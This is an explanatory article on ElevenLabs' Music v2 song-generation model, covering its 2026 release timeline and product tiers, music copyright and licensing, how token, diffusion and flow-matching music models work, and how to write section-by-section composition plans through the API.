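# ElevenLabs Music v2: how the May 2026 music generation model works, how it compares and what its licences allow

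## What ElevenLabs released in May 2026

Music v2 is an AI model that makes complete songs from written instructions. A user types a prompt, such as "a slow country ballad about a night train, female voice", and receives an audio file with melody, words, instruments and vocals already mixed. ElevenLabs, a company with offices in London and New York whose main business is synthetic speech, released the model in late May 2026, about ten months after its first music model.

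The law firm Venable (2026) argues that the term "AI music" lumps together very different things, including production tools and platforms that generate whole tracks, and that the industry needs an agreed vocabulary. Music v2 generates whole tracks, as do its best-known competitors, Suno and Udio.

### The company and its first music model

Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dąbkowski founded ElevenLabs in 2022 and launched it publicly in January 2023. Its software reads text aloud, copies voices and runs voice agents, programs that hold spoken conversations. Investors valued the company at $3.3 billion in January 2025. According to the investment research firm Sacra, a later funding round more than tripled that figure. On 5 May 2026, three weeks before Music v2 appeared, ElevenLabs named BlackRock and Nvidia among its newer backers. Speech has remained central to the business, and in September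 2026 the founders presented a new text-to-speech model in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026).

ElevenLabs released its first music model, Music v1, on 5 August 2025 under the name Eleven Music. The company promised "studio-grade music" within minutes, in any genre, with or without vocals and in many languages, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Eleven Music, new AI rival to Suno, launches with Kobalt, Merlin deals*. The terms of use barred customers from naming any artist, songwriter, song, album, label or publisher in a prompt, and from pasting in a recognisable stretch of existing lyrics.

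ElevenLabs' help page *What is Eleven Music?* has a fuller list of features under the same product name: complete tracks from a single prompt; control over genre, mood, structure and instruments; vocals in languages including English, Spanish, German and Japanese; and editing of individual sections and their lyrics after the song is generated. The Music v2 announcement repeats several of these features, which makes it harder to tell what was new.

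### What the company announced

The trade writer Wieduwilt, in *ElevenLabs launches Music v2 with mid-track genre transitions and section-by-section composition*, dates the release to 26 May 2026. ElevenLabs' own announcement, *Introducing Music v2*, makes several claims that need different kinds of checking.

Some of the promised improvements concern sound quality. ElevenLabs promised better vocals, instrumentation (which instruments play and how convincing they are) and arrangement (how the parts enter, drop out and fit together over a song) "across every genre". Listeners have to judge this, preferably without knowing which model they are hearing.

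According to ElevenLabs, one song can switch from opera to heavy metal and then return to opera, keep up rapid rap with tightly packed words, and contain non-musical sound effects, yet still hold together musically. Genre changes are demanding because the voice, the instruments and often the rhythm must all change while enough stays constant for a listener to hear one song. The company published no measurements with these claims, and press coverage adds none. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs Music v2 promises opera-to-metal transitions without losing musical coherence* repeats the same list in nearly the same words, so it is not independent evidence.

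Music v2 lets users regenerate one part of a track, such as the bridge, and leave the chorus exactly as it was. This is called inpainting, a term borrowed from image editing. Users can also build a song section by section, from intro to verse to chorus, which ElevenLabs contrasted with "generating short clips". That contrast somewhat overstates what is new, since the company had already advertised complete tracks and section editing for Eleven Music, and it describes the inpainting in Music v2 as "improved".

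ElevenLabs' developer changelog entry *Introducing Music v2*, which has the same title as the announcement, describes a new format for composition plans, the structured lists in which a user sets out a song's sections. In the new format, a plan is an ordered series of chunks, each of which is either a passage to generate or a reference to existing audio. The API still accepts the older Music v1 format, so users could already plan a song in sections before Music v2.

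Nishimura (2026), an outside developer, tried section-by-section generation within days of its release to developers. In *I Tried Out the New Ability to Generate Audio Data*, he asked for a Japanese pop song in five sections whose lengths added up to 32 seconds and received a file of 32.04 seconds. An orchestral piece planned at 45 seconds came out at 45.02. The two files show that building music section by section worked in practice, but they are a small sample from one tester, and their total lengths don't show whether each section began on time or whether the music was good.

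ElevenLabs also claimed that lyrics, vocals and arrangements "perform more reliably in the language you write in", with improvements across a growing number of languages, which it did not name in the announcement. "More reliably" could mean, for example, more accurate pronunciation, more natural stress or less drift into English, and a model might improve on one of these but not another.

The company's last claim is that Music v2 is "cleared for commercial use, so every track you generate is yours to use." This depends on contracts, so listening tests can't verify it. At release, The Decoder reported that commercial clearance starts only with the Starter plan, the cheapest paid plan.

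### Three products and a staggered release

ElevenLabs sells the model through three products. ElevenLabs' *ElevenMusic, ElevenCreative Music, and ElevenAPI*, a guide from June 2026, sorts them by customer.

ElevenMusic is a consumer app, on the web and on iPhones, for independent artists, hobbyists and anyone else who wants to make songs, remix other people's and share the results. According to ElevenLabs' *What is ElevenMusic?*, it needs a separate account and subscription. ElevenCreative is for content creators, marketing teams and businesses, who usually use music as one layer in a video, an advertisement or a podcast. ElevenAPI is a programming interface that lets developers' software request and receive audio automatically, so a game could use it to get new music during play.

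The products offer different tools even where they use the same model. *ElevenMusic vs. music in ElevenCreative* (White, 2026), a comparison ElevenLabs published in November, lists an editor for regenerating single sections and comparing takes as available only in ElevenMusic. The promises about rights also differ. In its June guide, ElevenLabs described tracks from ElevenCreative and ElevenAPI as "cleared for commercial use" and directed readers who need commercially usable music to those two products. It described ElevenMusic as a place for personal creation and community. Anyone relying on the launch announcement's phrase "every track you generate" therefore needs to know which product the track came from.

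ElevenLabs announced Music v2 for three products, but only ElevenMusic and ElevenCreative had it at launch. ElevenAPI was "coming soon", with early access through the sales team, and general access for developers began on 15 June.

ElevenLabs had released the ElevenMusic app on Apple's App Store a few weeks earlier, on 1 April, and followed it with a wider launch with more than 4,000 independent and emerging artists, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs officially launches ElevenMusic as AI music creation and streaming platform*.

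ElevenLabs released a successor, Music v2.5, in September. Writing for the company in *Introducing Music v2.5, our best music model yet*, Mulliner (2026) announced that it was now the default in ElevenMusic for songs that start from either a prompt or a reference track. She added that Music v2 "isn't going anywhere". The announcement covers only ElevenMusic. In ElevenAPI, developers specify the model with each request, so the app's new default should not affect software that uses Music v2. Since 11 September, a song made with ElevenLabs may have come from either model, so comparisons that don't name the version are hard to interpret.

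| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | ElevenLabs launches Music v1 as Eleven Music | Music Business Worldwide |
| 1 April 2026 | The ElevenMusic app reaches the App Store | Music Business Worldwide |
| 26 May 2026 | Music v2 goes live in ElevenMusic and ElevenCreative | Wieduwilt (date); ElevenLabs (products) |
| 15 June 2026 | Music v2 reaches ElevenAPI | Nishimura (date); ElevenLabs |
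| 10 September 2026 | ElevenLabs and Universal Music Group announce an agreement | ElevenLabs |
| 11 September 2026 | Music v2.5 becomes the default in ElevenMusic; Music v2 stays available | Mulliner |

ElevenLabs' agreement with Universal, its first with a major label, came one day before Music v2.5, but Mulliner states that the two are separate. ElevenLabs describes the deal as the start of a new platform, distinct from its existing music products, where fans will remix music by participating artists. The agreement is therefore no evidence about the music used to train Music v2, which had already been on sale for more than three months.

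### The two copyrights in a song

Disputes about AI music are hard to follow unless you know that a recorded song usually carries two copyrights, often with different owners. One covers the composition (the melody and lyrics). The music business calls this side "publishing", and songwriters generally manage it through a publisher. The other covers the sound recording of a particular performance. This is called the "master", and a record label typically owns or controls it.

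Dolly Parton wrote "I Will Always Love You" and released her own recording in 1974. Whitney Houston recorded the song in 1992, so there is one composition and two sound recordings. A film producer who wants Houston's version on a soundtrack needs a licence for her recording and another for Parton's composition. A singer who records a new version needs a licence only for the composition, because she uses neither existing recording.

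An AI developer that copies Houston's record into a training set copies both the recording and the song, since the recording contains the tune and the words. If the developer decides to license its training music, an agreement with the label alone does not cover the songwriter's rights. It is disputed whether the law requires the developer to get permission from either of them.

The two rights can apply differently to a model's output. Suppose a model produced a track with Parton's melody in a new synthetic voice, over new instruments. The composition's owner would have an obvious complaint. The owner of Houston's recording would have a much weaker one, at least in the United States, where the right in a recording covers only the recorded sounds, not imitations of them.

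ElevenLabs announced two partners with Music v1 because a song involves both a composition and a recording. Kobalt is a publisher that represents songwriters, and Merlin licenses recordings on behalf of independent labels. Each covers only the songs it represents. ElevenLabs also tied both partnerships to a later model with the working name Eleven Music Pro, so they do not establish what Music v1 was trained on.

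### Permission to train and permission to use

ElevenLabs often makes two assurances together. In the June guide, it described tracks from its professional products as "trained on licensed data and cleared for commercial use". This is slightly inaccurate, because the company trains a model, which then generates the tracks. The wording also blurs two separate permissions, one from rights holders allowing ElevenLabs to train on their data and one from ElevenLabs allowing customers to use the tracks commercially.

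A training licence lets an AI company train its model on a rights holder's music, and the rights holder usually wants payment. Shortly before launching Music v1, for instance, ElevenLabs signed an agreement with SourceAudio for access to millions of songs already cleared for AI training. A customer who makes a jingle is not a party to that agreement and will probably never see it.

Commercial rights are the rights an AI company gives its customers to use the music they generate. ElevenLabs' terms set out these rights for each plan, including whether a customer may put a jingle in an advertisement, sell it or release it on a streaming service.

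Either permission can exist without the other. A company could train on music without asking anyone and still grant its customers broad commercial rights over the results. When Music v1 came out, major record labels were suing Suno and Udio over the music in their training data, and a subscriber's right to use a song under those companies' terms would not have resolved that complaint. A company that had licensed all its training music could still restrict what customers do with the output. Mulliner writes that ElevenMusic users have rights in what they make on every plan, including the free one, but that commercial use varies by subscription and the app blocks downloads of tracks that reference other artists' songs.

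Commercial rights are also limited because ElevenLabs can promise only that it will not itself object to a customer's use of a track. A songwriter who has never dealt with ElevenLabs could still object if an output happened to repeat their melody. The terms for Music v1 left part of this risk with the customer, who agreed not to release any output that "it knew or should have known" was likely to infringe someone else's rights.

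## How a model turns text and lyrics into a song

ElevenLabs has published much more about what customers may do with Music v2 than about how the model works. Its launch announcement lists abilities and products but doesn't give the model's architecture (the design of its neural network), size or training method. The developer documentation, *Eleven Music*, describes the model's inputs and outputs but not the network itself. Users can upload about 30 seconds of audio to guide the style, and the model can generate tracks from 3 seconds to 5 minutes long as MP3 or WAV files.

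Customers can "finetune" the model on their own tracks, and the customised version is ready in about 5 to 10 minutes. That is far too short to retrain a large network, so ElevenLabs may instead be training an adapter, a small extra module that developers train while leaving the main network unchanged. Even if this guess is right, it reveals little about the rest of the model's design, because adapters work with several kinds of music model.

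Other companies also disclose little about their models. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) lists the architectures of Suno and Udio as undisclosed. Slightly more is public about Google's Lyria 3, which DeepLearning.AI's *Gemini's Music Generator* describes as a latent diffusion model, one of the methods explained below.

The explanation below therefore describes the methods that published systems use, not Music v2 itself. Music v2 probably uses similar methods. Modrzejewski and colleagues found that the basic generative methods in the systems they tabulated all date from 2023 or earlier, and that newer systems differ mainly in what they generate, how developers refine them after training and whether they plan a song first.

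### From sound waves to tokens or latents

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, which trace the shape of the sound wave. At 44.1 kHz, the rate CDs use, each channel needs 44,100 samples per second, so a three-minute stereo track contains 44,100 × 180 × 2 = 15,876,000 samples. Some early neural networks generated audio one sample at a time, so a whole song would take millions of predictions in a row.

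Most current systems compress the audio first. An encoder turns a recording into a much shorter sequence, and a decoder turns that sequence back into sound. Developers train both on real recordings to make the decoder's output as close as possible to the original. A separate network, the generator, learns to produce new sequences in the same compressed form. To make a song, the generator produces a sequence from the user's text and lyrics, and the decoder converts it into audio.

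The sequence can consist of tokens or latents. A token is an entry from a fixed list, called a codebook. A latent is a set of numbers that can take any value, so it can record finer differences.

MusicGen, an open model from 2023 that many researchers still build on, generates music as tokens. Its encoder divides the audio into 50 frames per second and represents each frame with four tokens, each from a codebook of 2,048 entries. The first token gives a rough version of the sound, and each of the others corrects some of the remaining error. The model therefore generates 200 tokens for every second of music.

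Correction tokens preserve more detail, but they can make the generator's task harder. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this at the Chinese company StepFun. Designs with several tokens per frame reconstructed real recordings better than a design with one, but they produced worse music when a language model had to generate the tokens. With correction tokens devoted to fine acoustic detail, StepFun's in-house music experts found both the sound and the music poor. With several tokens that all carried musical information, the sound was good but the music was weak. A single token per frame slightly reduced sound quality but kept the music good, so StepFun chose that design.

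Tokens that are easy to predict leave out much of the information in a recording. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained the encoder described in *Qwen-Music Technical Report* to preserve the lyrics, melody and harmony in its tokens. It produces 25 tokens per second from a codebook of 32,768 entries, or 375 bits per second, compared with about 1.4 million for uncompressed CD audio. A later stage must supply much of the character of the voice, the left-right placement of instruments and other fine detail.

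Latents keep more of this detail. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026), a report on an open music model, describes compressing 48 kHz stereo audio into 25 latents per second, each a set of 64 numbers. The 1,920-fold compression it reports is the reduction in time steps, from 48,000 to 25 per second. The total count of numbers falls 60-fold, from 96,000 to 1,600 per second.

### Predicting tokens one after another

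A token-based music model works much like the language model behind a chatbot. It takes the style description, the lyrics and all the music tokens so far, and calculates each codebook entry's probability of being the next token. The software draws one entry according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the song ends. Developers train the model on real songs by adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

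The lyrics are usually in the same sequence as the music, so every music token can depend on every word. The method also makes it easy to continue a song, because the model only has to generate more tokens.

Its main drawback is that the number of steps grows with the length of the song. MusicGen reduces the number by starting its four streams of tokens one step apart, so that the network can predict one token from each stream at every step. A 30-second clip then takes 1,503 steps instead of 6,000, with a small loss of quality. Mistakes can also build up, since each new token depends on the earlier ones and the model doesn't go back to change them.

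### Turning noise into music

Diffusion and flow matching usually work on latents and generate all parts of a passage together. The software starts with random noise with the same dimensions as a song's latents and changes it, over a number of steps, into latents that decode to music. For diffusion, developers add noise to the latents of real songs and train a network to predict that noise. The software then uses the network's predictions to remove some of the noise at each step.

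Flow matching, which both Qwen-Music and StepAudio 3 Music use, trains the network to predict a direction from noise towards music. In slightly simplified notation, the training objective is:

L = E ‖ v(yₜ, t, c) − (h − ε) ‖², where yₜ = (1 − t) ε + t h

- h is the latents of a real song.
- ε is random noise of the same shape as h.
- t is a number between 0 and 1, which the training software draws at random.
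- yₜ is a mixture of the two: pure noise at t = 0 and the real song at t = 1.
- c is the condition, meaning the style text, the lyrics and any other input.
- v is the network, which takes yₜ, t and c and predicts the direction from noise to song.
- h − ε is the correct direction.
- ‖ … ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the prediction and the correct direction.
- E is the average over many songs, samples of noise and values of t.
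- L is the loss, the number that training makes as small as possible.

Suppose one number in the song's latents is 0.8 and the matching noise is −0.4. At t = 0.25, the mixture is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1, and the correct direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Moving from −0.1 at a rate of 1.2 between t = 0.25 and t = 1 gives −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8, the value in the real song.

When a user requests a song, the software has no real song to aim at. It starts from pure noise, runs the network to get a direction, moves a short way in that direction and runs the network again. A single jump would usually fail because, near the start, the noise could lead to many different songs, and the network can predict only an average of their directions. As the music takes shape, that average covers fewer possible songs.

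Developers can train a copy of a model to take fewer, longer steps, a technique called distillation. Gong and colleagues used it to cut ACE-Step 1.5 from 50 steps to 8. On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, the distilled model generates a four-minute track in about one second.

The software can also adjust how strongly the text influences the music. In training, developers leave the text out of some examples, so the network learns to make predictions with and without it. During generation, the software can calculate both predictions and exaggerate the difference between them. The music then follows the prompt more closely but is somewhat less varied. Since every step covers the whole passage, the same process can keep most of a recording and generate only a missing part.

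### What compression does to cost

The three-minute stereo track contains almost 16 million samples. *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2024) describes a Stability AI model that represents music with 21.5 latents per second, so the track becomes 180 × 21.5 = 3,870 latents.

Most of these systems use a transformer, a type of network that compares each position in a sequence with many or all of the others. A full comparison of 3,870 latents covers about 15 million pairs of positions. The uncompressed track would have about 63 trillion pairs if each moment's left and right samples shared one position, so compression cuts this part of the work by a factor of about four million. Even after compression, a five-minute song needs nearly three times as many comparisons as a three-minute one.

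Published systems differ widely in how long a sequence they would need for the same three minutes.

| System | Rate per second | Length for three minutes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen | 200 tokens | 36,000 | Modrzejewski and colleagues |
| StepAudio 3 Music | 50 tokens | 9,000 | Feng and colleagues |
| Qwen-Music | 25 tokens | 4,500 | Qwen Team |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 25 latents | 4,500 | Gong and colleagues |
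| Stability AI's 2024 model | 21.5 latents | 3,870 | Evans and colleagues |

Qwen-Music's language model must run 4,500 times in a row to produce the tokens for three minutes of music. The fast version of ACE-Step 1.5 takes eight steps for a track of any length, but each step processes the entire track. Which method is faster depends on the size of the networks, the number of steps and the hardware. On quality, Modrzejewski and colleagues cite only one study that compared token prediction with flow matching on the same data and architecture. It found trade-offs, and neither method was better overall.

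### One model plans and another renders

Many recent systems combine the two methods. A language model, the planner, generates a compact outline of the song. A diffusion or flow-matching model, the renderer, turns the outline into latents, and a decoder turns the latents into audio. The planner can set the structure of a song several minutes long without specifying every detail of the sound.

Developers put different things in the outline. In ACE-Step 1.5, the planner writes the tempo, key, duration and structure as text, and adds lyrics and a fuller description if the user has given little. It also produces codes that roughly describe the audio, at five per second, or 900 for three minutes of music. A renderer with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) supplies the remaining detail.

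Qwen-Music can plan the vocal melody first. Its 3-billion-parameter language model generates a rough melody at 6.25 tokens per second, then the full sequence at 25. Each melody token records how far the pitch is above or below the middle of the singer's range in that song. This keeps the shape of the tune but removes most information about its key and the singer's register, which gives the style text more influence over the result.

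StepAudio 3 Music and YuE2, an open model from several universities and companies, can both begin with a human-readable score in ABC notation, which represents notes, chords and bars with ordinary letters and symbols. *YuE2* (2026) describes a network of about 3.58 billion parameters that generates the score, then 25 tokens per second and finally 25 latents per second. *Music Circuit* (2026), a study of how YuE2 handles style, points out that a style tag in the prompt can influence the score, the tokens and the final sound, since a genre involves typical melodies and harmonies as well as instruments and ways of singing.

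The YuE2 developers also tested whether the score improves the music. They generated songs with and without one, using the same trained model and prompts, and asked experts to compare them. The experts preferred the song with a score in 49.3% of judgments and the song without one in 34.6%, and the rest were ties. This is good evidence that planning helped this model, but the size of the benefit is less certain because the main training task included a score, so the model may have had less practice working without one.

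A readable plan also lets a user change a melody or chord in the score and generate a new recording from it. In tests reported in *YuE2*, such edits changed the intended notes and harmonies and left most of the other musical content alone. Feng and colleagues caution that their evaluation of StepAudio 3 Music doesn't measure whether the audio follows the individual notes, chords and bars in the plan.

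Splitting the work also creates a mismatch between training and use. Developers usually train the renderer on plans extracted from real recordings, but in use it receives the planner's plans, which contain kinds of errors absent from its training data. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe this mismatch as a drawback of the design. One remedy is to train the renderer on imperfect plans as well.

A better renderer can't restore information that the plan has lost, either. StepFun tried renderers with 0.9 billion, 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same tokens, and the larger ones weren't consistently better. The company concluded that the tokens were the limiting factor, so it kept the smallest renderer and focused on improving the tokens.

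With Music v2, software can request a composition plan and then submit it to generate the audio, according to ElevenLabs' developer changelog. This makes Music v2 look like a hybrid of this type but doesn't show that it is one, because a company could put a text plan in front of any kind of generator.

### Why songs are harder than instrumental clips

A song has to meet more requirements than a short instrumental clip, which can succeed if it sounds good and keeps to one mood. The singer must deliver the given words in order, to a melody that fits the words and the chords, while the accompaniment follows the same chords. The voice must also remain recognisably the same singer's. An error in one part can spoil another. For example, a good vocal line sounds wrong over the chords of a different section.

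A finished recording mixes the voice and the instruments into one signal. Tokens for the full mix have to describe both at once, which makes it harder for a model to learn how the words relate to the voice. YuE2's predecessor, presented in *YuE*, therefore predicts the vocals and the accompaniment as separate tracks. It also receives its instructions in stages that follow the song's structure, to help it keep its place in the lyrics in songs up to five minutes long.

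Themes must also return. If a chorus starts 45 seconds into a song and comes back at 2 minutes 15 seconds, the two choruses begin 2,250 tokens apart at 25 tokens per second, or 18,000 apart at MusicGen's rate. The model must reproduce the melody across that distance while allowing for new words or a fuller arrangement, a problem that doesn't arise in a ten-second clip.

Qwen-Music's developers address it in one of their training formats, where the melody plan contains a single melody for each type of section, so one chorus melody represents every chorus in the song. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* presents this as a way to make the model reuse the tune as a guide without copying it moment by moment.

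Repetition is difficult for the renderer too. StepAudio 3 Music renders audio in 30-second pieces and passes only the last two seconds of each piece to the next. This is enough to join the pieces smoothly, but the renderer no longer has access to earlier audio. If a distinctive guitar sound from the first chorus needs to return two minutes later, the tokens have to carry that information.

Training data for songs also takes more preparation. A recording seldom comes with lyrics timed to the singing or labels for its verses and choruses. StepFun used software to separate the voice from the instruments, transcribe the words with their timings and divide each song into sections. The company then matched each line of lyrics to its section. Mistakes at any of these stages can end up in the training data, so StepFun removed or labelled songs with unreliable transcriptions. It had more than 100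 million songs and over 5 million hours of audio to work with, compared with about 346,000 hours for YuE2.

The training objectives above measure how well a model predicts tokens or latents. They don't directly measure whether a chorus is memorable or a singer sounds convincing. Listeners can often recognise a dull chorus or unconvincing singing more easily than developers can define it, so many developers add a stage of training on people's preferences. For StepAudio 3 Music, experts ranked four versions of a song for each of about 2,000 sets of instructions, and the developers trained the model to favour the highest-ranked version over the lowest. Modrzejewski and colleagues found some form of preference or reward training in 11 of the 25 song systems from 2025 and 2026 in their survey. They also warn that such training can make a model's output less varied.

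## Specifying a song section by section

When a user types only a prompt, Music v2 sets how long each verse lasts, when the chorus arrives and what changes between them. A composition plan lets the user specify these details instead. A request can contain a prompt or a plan, but not both.

Developers write a plan in JSON, a text format that both people and software can read. Each plan is an ordered list of chunks. Chunks that reuse stored audio are useful mainly for editing a finished song. *Composition plans*, ElevenLabs' current developer guide, lists five basic fields for a chunk that generates a new section.

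| Field | What the user enters | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| text | The section's name, its lyrics and any short cues | Any language for lyrics |
| duration_ms | The section's length in milliseconds | 3,000 to 120,000 |
| positive_styles | Sounds and directions to include | Up to 50, in English |
| negative_styles | Sounds and directions to avoid | Up to 50, in English; may be empty |
| context_adherence | How closely the section follows its neighbours | low, medium or high (the default) |

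Tempo and key have no separate fields, so a user who wants 120 beats per minute in C major adds "120 BPM" and "C major" to the styles, alongside phrases such as "warm acoustic guitar". ElevenLabs guarantees the length of each section but not its tempo or key.

### Lyrics, sounds and cues

The text field mixes several kinds of material, and the punctuation shows the model which is which. A chorus might look like this:

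```
[Chorus]
Leave a light on for the morning
(ooh, ooh)
{drum fill}
```

The square brackets contain the section's name, and the plain line is a lyric. Parentheses mark wordless sounds for the singer, such as a hum or an "ooh". Curly braces contain a short cue, here a drum fill after the last sung sound. Anything that applies to the whole section, such as the type of voice, goes in the styles.

The model sings any text outside braces, according to *ElevenLabs Music v2* (2026), a guide by Scenario, a company that hosts the model. Someone who types "soft piano, slow build" without braces may therefore hear those words sung. For an instrumental section, Scenario recommends putting the directions in braces and adding "vocals" to the styles to avoid. It also reports that sections with almost no sound, such as long silences or very low drones, sometimes fail to generate.

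The notation varies between products. ElevenLabs' *Music*, the guide to the ElevenCreative editor, recommends square brackets for instrumental directions such as a guitar solo, while the developer guide uses braces.

A developer file from ElevenLabs, also titled *Music*, limits the text of a chunk to 6,132 characters, with up to 30 lines of 200 characters each. This total seems to come from Music v1, which had separate fields for a section's name (up to 100 characters) and its lyrics (also up to 30 lines of 200). Music v2 has apparently joined the two fields into one, since their combined 6,100 characters plus two brackets and 30 line breaks make exactly 6,132.

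### A pop song in five chunks

The developer guide includes a complete plan for a short pop song. The table below shows the plan with shortened style lists. Every chunk has context_adherence set to high.

| Section | Starts at | Length | Lyrics | Include | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse 1 | 0:00 | 16 s | 4 lines | upbeat pop, clear female voice, acoustic guitar, 120 BPM, C major | dark, slow tempo, a cappella |
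| Verse 2 | 0:16 | 16 s | 4 lines | confident vocals, steady drums, added bass | sparse, quiet |
| Pre-chorus | 0:32 | 8 s | 2 lines | rising synth melody, driving drums | dropping out |
| Chorus | 0:40 | 16 s | 4 lines | anthemic vocals, full band | minimal, stripped back |
| Outro | 0:56 | 8 s | None | repeating guitar melody, softening drums | vocals, abrupt ending |

The lengths add up to 64 seconds, and each section fills a whole number of bars. In a song with four beats to the bar, a section of n bars lasts n × 240 / BPM seconds. At 120 BPM a bar takes 2 seconds, so the sections last 8, 8, 4, 8 and 4 bars, and each line of the verses gets two bars. If the user changed the tempo to 128 BPM but kept the lengths, a 16-second verse would last about 8.5 bars and end mid-bar. Eight bars at that tempo take 15 seconds.

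The developer sends this plan to the API with the model's name and gets back one audio file. The default format for Music v2 is now an MP3 at 192 kilobits per second, so the 64-second song is about 1.5 megabytes. The developer can also request a timestamp for each word, which would help to sync subtitles or a lyric video.

### What changed from Music v1

ElevenLabs used the same song as its example for Music v1, so the two formats are easy to compare. The plan in the June 2026 version of ElevenLabs' *Composition plans* starts with global styles for the whole song, including genre, voice, tempo and key. It then lists the sections, each with its own local styles, length and lyrics.

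Music v2 has no global styles. When ElevenLabs rewrote the example, it moved six of the eight global styles into the first verse and combined them with two of that verse's local styles. It left the local styles of the later sections unchanged, so none of those sections includes a female voice, 120 BPM or C major in its styles.

The first chunk matters most because it now takes the place of the global styles and, according to ElevenLabs' *Music inpainting*, influences every chunk that follows. ElevenLabs recommends at least six or seven styles in the early chunks, until the song's direction is clear, and suggests adding general phrases such as "great production quality" to reach that number. Reordering the chunks can therefore change the song's style as well as its structure. If a user moved the chorus of the example to the front without editing its styles, the song would open with instructions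 for a powerful voice and a full band but no genre, tempo or key.

Scenario, by contrast, tells users to define the song's identity in every section, because later sections can otherwise drift away from it. Neither company supports its advice with a published test. Part of the disagreement may come from their default settings, since context_adherence defaults to medium on Scenario's platform and high on ElevenLabs' own. Either way, repeating the genre and voice in each chunk is an easy precaution, as a chunk has room for up to 50 styles on ElevenLabs' API and 10 on Scenario's.

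The high setting keeps a section consistent with those around it, low lets it differ, and medium falls between the two. A user might choose low for a bridge meant to surprise the listener. Scenario found that combining low with contrasting styles gives incoherent results, and it advises against mixing unrelated genres in one song. However, ElevenLabs advertised a track that moves from opera to heavy metal.

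The new text field also lets a user place a cue between two lines by putting it in braces. Music v1 accepted only words and sounds to sing or speak in its lyrics, so an instruction such as "whispered" or "guitar solo" had to go in the styles and applied to the whole section.

Developers who saved plans for Music v1 will have to convert them. The old format works only with the old model, which ElevenLabs plans to remove on 31 January 2027.

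### Section lengths and the maximum for a song

By default, Music v1 followed the planned length of each section exactly. Developers could switch this off with the respect_sections_durations setting, and the model would then lengthen some sections and shorten others while keeping the total length the same. ElevenLabs' *Compose music*, the June 2026 reference for Music v1, states that looser timing generally improved music quality and shortened the wait. According to the developer guide from the same month, it also made transitions more natural.

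ElevenLabs confirmed in a changelog entry that Music v2 always enforces the planned lengths and ignores that setting. This suits an advertisement in which the music must change at a particular moment, but a songwriter who cares more about natural phrasing than exact timing can no longer let the lengths vary. ElevenLabs doesn't explain whether strict timing still reduces quality in Music v2.

A plan can have up to 30 chunks of 3 to 120 seconds each, and the whole song can last from 3 seconds to 10 minutes. A ten-minute song therefore needs at least five chunks, and if it uses all 30, they average 20 seconds each. Music v1 had the same limits.

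Other pages give a shorter maximum. The Decoder reported five minutes at launch, and ElevenLabs' overview page for the model gave the same figure in both June and December. The API already accepted requests for ten minutes of music in June, so a later increase can't explain the difference. ElevenLabs' guides to composition plans and to ElevenCreative also give ten minutes. The overview page is probably out of date, and ten minutes is the better figure to use when writing a plan.

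Companies that resell the model can set lower limits. Scenario, for example, allows up to 20 sections in a plan and limits songs made from a single prompt to three minutes.

### Three files from an outside developer

Nishimura tested the plans on 17 June 2026. Besides the Japanese pop song and the orchestral piece, he made a short instrumental in the style of city pop, a polished Japanese genre of the 1970s and 1980s. All three files were close to their planned lengths.

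| Piece | Planned sections (seconds) | Planned total | Length of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| City pop | 3 + 4.5 + 3 | 10.5 s | 10.512 s |
| Japanese pop | 4 + 8 + 6 + 11 + 3 | 32 s | 32.040 s |
| Orchestral | 12 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 3 | 45 s | 45.024 s |

The small excess probably comes from the file format. An MP3 stores sound in whole frames of 1,152 samples, or 24 milliseconds at the 48 kHz rate that Nishimura chose. His files have 438, 1,335 and 1,876 frames, and each is less than two frames longer than planned. Music v2 kept to the planned total lengths, as ElevenLabs promised.

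The changes between sections are harder to judge. Nishimura asked for 128 BPM in the pop song, and at that tempo, with four beats to the bar, none of his five sections lasts a whole number of bars. The 11-second chorus, for example, lasts about 5.9 bars. The model must have altered the tempo, cut some bars short or changed the music a little before or after the planned moment, but the file's length isn't enough to determine which. Word timings would help, since the first word of the chorus should come about 18 seconds in, but Nishimura downloaded only the audio.

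He thought the pop song "came out nicely" despite "some dubious parts", and he advised against putting too many words into a short chunk. His longest piece lasted 45 seconds, so he didn't test continuity over several minutes, when a model is more likely to lose a melody or change the singer's voice.

### Letting the model draft the plan

Writing a plan by hand is slow, so developers can have ElevenLabs' software draft one. The developer sends a prompt of up to 4,100 characters and, optionally, a length. The API returns a complete plan with sections, styles and lyrics, which the developer can edit before requesting any audio. ElevenLabs' *Create composition plan* also lets developers submit an existing plan as the starting point for a new one.

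Drafting a plan costs no credits, though ElevenLabs limits how often each customer can do it. A user can therefore compare several structures for the same song and pay only to generate the best one. Nishimura found that the request still needs an API key.

His city pop piece started as one of these drafts. He described a soft intro, a brighter main groove and a clean ending, and he got three chunks with those names. The first chunk set the genre and tempo, while the other two described only what the instruments should do. The first chunk listed five styles to include, fewer than the six or seven that ElevenLabs recommends. He had asked for 10 seconds, but the plan lasted 10.5, and so did the audio. Half a second would matter in an advertisement with a fixed slot, so it's worth adding up the chunk lengths before using a draft.

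Developers also need to name the model when they ask for a draft. The request defaults to Music v1, and submitting a plan in the v1 format to Music v2 causes an error.

### Editing sections without code

ElevenCreative offers similar controls on screen. A user can add or delete sections, drag them to change their length, rewrite the lyrics and list styles to include or exclude. They can also type an instruction such as "Make the chorus more energetic". The audio doesn't change until the user clicks Generate. ElevenLabs suggests starting with about 30 seconds of music and refining it to settle the song's sound before adding the next section.

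ElevenLabs added a dedicated editor, Composer, to ElevenMusic on 25 August 2026. Users can start with their own lyrics, an existing track, a prompt or a blank page. They can then change each section's style, tempo, energy, instruments, key or length, according to ElevenLabs' *Composer*. They can also swap sections, repeat a chorus or add an outro.

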